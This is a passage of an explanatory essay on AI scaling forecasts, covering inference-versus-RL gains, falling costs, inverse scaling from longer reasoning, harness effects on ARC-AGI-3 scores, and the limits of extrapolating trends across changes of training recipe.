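ARC Prize instead saw the result as a breakthrough that GPT-4 could not have achieved with any amount of compute. Retries alone can't easily explain the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7%, since six attempts aren't much brute force. But Ord's complaint was about the step from o1, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

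### How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of RL training from that of longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumed was its base. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it to the length of the earlier model's answers. The gap between the line and the earlier model's score at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

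| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The split between training and inference depends on how their joint effect is counted. Longer reasoning helps this model because training taught it to use the extra tokens, and the older model might have gained little from a budget 30 times as large. Ord counts this joint effect entirely as inference. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested the reasoning model with its thinking switched off and credited about half of the improvement to training. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their method errs in the other direction, toward training.

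Ord's table shows that most of the improvement was available only to users who paid for long answers. Developers train a model once, but they pay for its reasoning every time someone uses it.

### Does the cost last?

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this burden is real but temporary. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which made it about three times cheaper despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold per year, while Ord had assumed about fourfold.

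Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, maths and software benchmarks has fallen steeply. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

The price of reaching last year's score can fall even while bills for the newest, record-breaking models rise. A chart that shows only record-breaking models leaves out the falling price.

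An AI's cost can also rise because its tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes plotting that cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. The fraction stays flat if the AI's cost grows only in step with the size of its tasks, and rises if its cost for the same task goes up.

The charts in that post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction without showing which case is more common. In a later piece, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share hasn't risen. An AI that succeeds half the time needs about two tries per success, so each success would cost about 6% as much as a person, plus the cost of checking the work. That cost could still rise a lot before it became the obstacle.

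### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

So far, more computation has meant better answers, or at least no worse ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which the curve slopes down. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but 85% to 90% with long reasoning.

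The team compared shorter and longer reasoning in two setups. In one, they set a budget by asking for more or less reasoning. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such drop when the team set the budget. This suggests that R1 may write more when it is already confused, so the length would be a symptom of the mistake. Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both setups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

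The same problem is worse when a chart pools different questions. ARC Prize found that o3's slower answers were wrong more often. But hard puzzles take longer, so this doesn't show that o3 would have done better by stopping sooner.

Gema and colleagues set out to find failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their result shows that a test-time curve can fall, but not that it usually does.

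### One model, two scores

Even a plot of one model depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, runs its actions and controls what it retains from earlier steps. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

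| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

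With the standard harness, the score mostly rises with the effort setting, apart from a sharp dip at "low". From "medium" upwards, the cost falls as the score rises, probably because Astra needed fewer moves once it had worked out a game. A chart of score against dollars would therefore slope downwards over that range. An effort setting is an instruction to the model, so the compute it leads to has to be measured separately.

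The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every developer, and now publishes both results.

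Either choice is defensible if it is the same for every model being compared. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had done the same. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

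## Can a trend be extrapolated across a change of recipe?

A scaling curve covers one recipe, while a frontier trend includes every new recipe that developers found along the way. Forecasters can go wrong by extending the old recipe's curve, which misses what a new method adds, or by extending the frontier trend, which assumes that another new method will arrive on time.

### Two S-curves and a straight line

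Suppose each recipe raises scores along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Developers start using recipe A in year 0 and find recipe B in year 3. Each recipe eventually adds 30 points.

| Year | Points from A | Points from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 6 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
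| 7 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The total rises by exactly 10 points a year from year 1 to year 6, although neither recipe sustains that rate for more than two years.

Suppose two people in year 3 forecast the score for year 6. One knows the curve for recipe A and predicts 30. The other extends the trend line and predicts 55, which turns out to be right because a second recipe is found. In year 6, they use the same methods to forecast year 9. The first now knows the curves for both recipes and predicts 60, while the other predicts 85. If nobody finds a third recipe, the score will be 60. The total rose by 10 points a year before each forecast, so you can't tell from the chart which forecaster to trust.

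The trend also depends on when B arrives. If B had arrived a year later, the totals for years 3 to 6 would have been 25, 30, 35 and 45. Progress would have looked as if it had ended during the two slow years, and then the old slope would have returned, 10 points lower.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to METR's time horizons. They treat base models and reasoning as two technologies, each with its own S-curve, and multiply their effects, which is equivalent to adding them on a log scale, as in the table. In their fit, growth in base-model ability began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026. On this view, extending METR's exponential means predicting further breakthroughs.

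They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling when growth begins to slow. Two months earlier, o3's horizon was 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be around four hours. In the month the paper came out, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lowest of its alternative estimates was above five. METR's newer tasks account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

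The fit had a weakness that a reader could have spotted beforehand. It minimised errors in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm, so a 10-minute miss counted the same for GPT-2, with its 2-second horizon, as for GPT-5. As a result, the early models had almost no influence on the curve, although they provide most of the evidence for exponential growth. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make one, and their single S-curve illustrates that fragility.

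### The "wall" of late 2024

The move from larger pretraining runs to RL training is the real case that most resembles the table. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that bigger models were disappointing their developers. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reported that OpenAI's new model Orion improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5, and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. According to the same story, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted, and Google's next Gemini was also falling short. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is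 no wall".

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* warned that the reports could be accurate and still easy to misread. None of these articles gives a loss figure, so they can't show whether the models did worse than their fitted curves predicted. The companies were comparing Orion with the leap they had hoped for, and a model can fall short of such hopes even if its loss exactly matches a flattening curve.

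OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which made a rough test possible. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to the eight Llama 3 models, assuming that Meta's methods had changed little in the eight months over which it released them. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it scored about as well as the trend implied, or better. Mertens and colleagues found the opposite in their regression. Much of the disagreement is about how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Outsiders usually put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26, but Mertens and colleagues used an estimate about 20 times higher. The Llama comparison also favors scaling, because OpenAI's methods presumably improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

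The evidence that pretraining stopped following its scaling curve is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that OpenAI found a better way to spend its money.

### A better model from less compute

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, and therefore less than 10^27 FLOP.

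Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can instead spend $20 million and $2 million, which cuts the total cost about ninefold. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough figure and varies by benchmark.

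GPT-5 would therefore lie above and to the left of GPT-4.5 on a plot of scores against training compute. Someone who had fitted a line to earlier GPT models would have expected GPT-5 to be worse because it used less compute. Over the same period, METR's horizon and Epoch's index both rose faster than they had before 2024. The people who said scaling was dead had assumed that the curve for one training recipe applied to the whole field.

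"Less compute" here refers to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

### How well does RL scale?

The argument then moved to the new recipe. In October 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated how far RL training could go:

1. On OpenAI's two o1 charts, accuracy rises half as fast with RL compute as with test-time compute. Matching the gain from 100 times the test-time compute therefore takes 100², or 10,000, times the RL compute.
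2. A chart from the launch of o3 roughly agrees. Four tenfold increases in RL compute took accuracy on AIME, the maths exam, from about 26% to 88%.
3. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, and it did about as well as o1 would have done with three times as many tokens per answer.
4. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Other estimates equate that with 1,000 times the test-time compute, so a jump of the same size through RL would take 1,000², or a million, times the RL compute.

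Ord calls this "breathtakingly inefficient", yet thinks RL had been a bargain so far, because it started from almost nothing. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute, the bill grows like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

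xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company had already reached the middle row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning. After that, cheap RL scaling would be over.

Epoch AI had reached a similar view of the costs a month earlier. It cited an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, but doubted that they could sustain that pace for much more than a year. At that pace, a developer would go from the second row to the last within a year.

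### How solid is the 10,000?

The cost arithmetic holds for any slope, but the slope is much less certain. It depends on Ord's guess that each unlabelled compute axis covers a factor of 100. If the RL axis covered a factor of 30 instead, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to about 900-fold. Even if Ord's guess is right, the result depends on the shape of the curve. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the compute on a straight line through the ends of the RL chart (33% and 66%), and about 11,000 times on an S-curve.

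All the published training curves Ord used are for one exam, AIME. In its reply, Epoch AI calls the data on RL scaling "thin", which is fair.

The comparison of o1 with o3 has a different problem, since OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of RL. In another essay that month, Ord points out that comparing released models credits RL with gains from every other improvement. Correcting for that would make the returns on RL look worse.

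Ord's largest assumption is that the recipe stays the same. Ord applies the slope of OpenAI's early methods to all six tenfold steps of a millionfold increase.

### What the RL scaling studies found

Researchers outside OpenAI have since published RL curves with numbers on both axes. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and fitted

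R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on unseen problems, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000.

The ceiling, however, differed from recipe to recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Smaller batches of problems and shorter answers gave faster progress at first, but larger batches and longer answers led to higher ceilings. A bigger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Extending the first recipe's curve would have underestimated the ceiling.

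Under the team's formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute. Their best recipe had a B of 2.01, so it needs about 4 times the compute. Ord's reading of the o1 chart corresponds to a B of about 0.3, which would require about 11,000 times the compute.

The two figures are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Khatri and colleagues followed single runs on about 53,000 problems, which the model saw repeatedly, while nobody outside OpenAI knows what each point on the o1 chart represents. The steeper curve also doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Once a model has made 80% of the gain possible under its recipe, another tenfold increase in compute delivers nearly all of the rest. To go further, developers have to change the recipe in a way that raises the ceiling.

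It is hard to tell in advance when performance will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against log compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A model trained on 48,000 maths problems stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding ones, levelled off on several tests, as the S-curve implied. Forecasts were generally accurate for maths but less reliable for coding and planning.

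The slope of an RL curve also depends on the model that RL starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games and then used RL to train them on chess puzzles. The more games a model was pretrained on, the faster it improved with RL compute. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The RL curve was also steeper after longer pretraining for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. If this holds for frontier models, a slope measured on a base model from 2024 would be too low for a better one, and RL forecasts would need to account for pretraining.

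Most of these checks extrapolate only about twofold beyond the fitted data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) claims reliable extrapolation of up to 100-fold after replacing average reward with an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. An Elo rating has no fixed maximum, so it avoids one reason accuracy curves bend.

### Did cheap RL scaling end?

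Frontier scores kept rising into September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. This doesn't refute Ord's forecast, which was about cost. OpenAI could have achieved the higher score through much more RL at the cost Ord forecast, a larger pretraining run, longer reasoning or a better recipe. It hasn't published the compute figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

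Ord also drew the stronger conclusion that longer reasoning was the only form of compute scaling left. That now looks doubtful, because Astra rose above the trend for problems solved without written reasoning, and longer answers can't explain that rise. But better methods could have produced it without any extra compute.

### When is extrapolation reasonable?

A forecast from a scaling plot deserves some trust if it meets four conditions:

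1. The recipe stays the same. A change as small as the precision of one layer can move the ceiling of an RL curve.
2. The inputs are still available. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a shortage of code to train on. On the reference formula, 100 times the compute of a Chinchilla-sized run should cut the reducible loss from 0.156 to 0.069. If the developer has no more text and can only enlarge the model, it falls to about 0.09, and it can never go below about 0.076.
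3. The distance is modest compared with the range of the data. Doubling the compute of a long, stable run is reasonable. At 300 times the largest run, curves that fit the same pretraining data equally well already differed by a factor of 14 or more in compute.
4. The forecaster can give a reason for the next step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in 2024 that scaling laws are "empirical regularities", and that he would bet on them continuing without being certain. That is a reasonable bet on an existing recipe, but a forecast that needs a new one should name a candidate.

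In November 2024, people who expected progress to continue could easily name a candidate for the next recipe, so their reason didn't depend on the shape of any trend line. o1 had been out for two months, and Hu and Tong's article on the plateau quoted one of its developers, Noam Brown, on how much a poker program had gained from 20 seconds of thinking.

People can also overestimate how much a change of recipe will speed up progress. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a rapid improvement in the quality of RL environments, the tasks and automatic graders that models train on, is unlikely to produce the above-trend burst of progress that some people expect. Developers have been improving environments all along, so the trend already includes the usual rate of improvement.

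Past recipe changes are weaker evidence for extrapolating the trend than they seem, because there have been so few. If a new recipe had only an even chance of arriving on time, two in a row would still do so a quarter of the time. It is more honest to give separate forecasts with and without the next recipe. In the invented example, the year 6 forecasts for year 9 are 85 points with a third recipe and 60 without it. Someone who thinks a third recipe is as likely as not should report both forecasts rather than their average, 72.5, which neither scenario produces.
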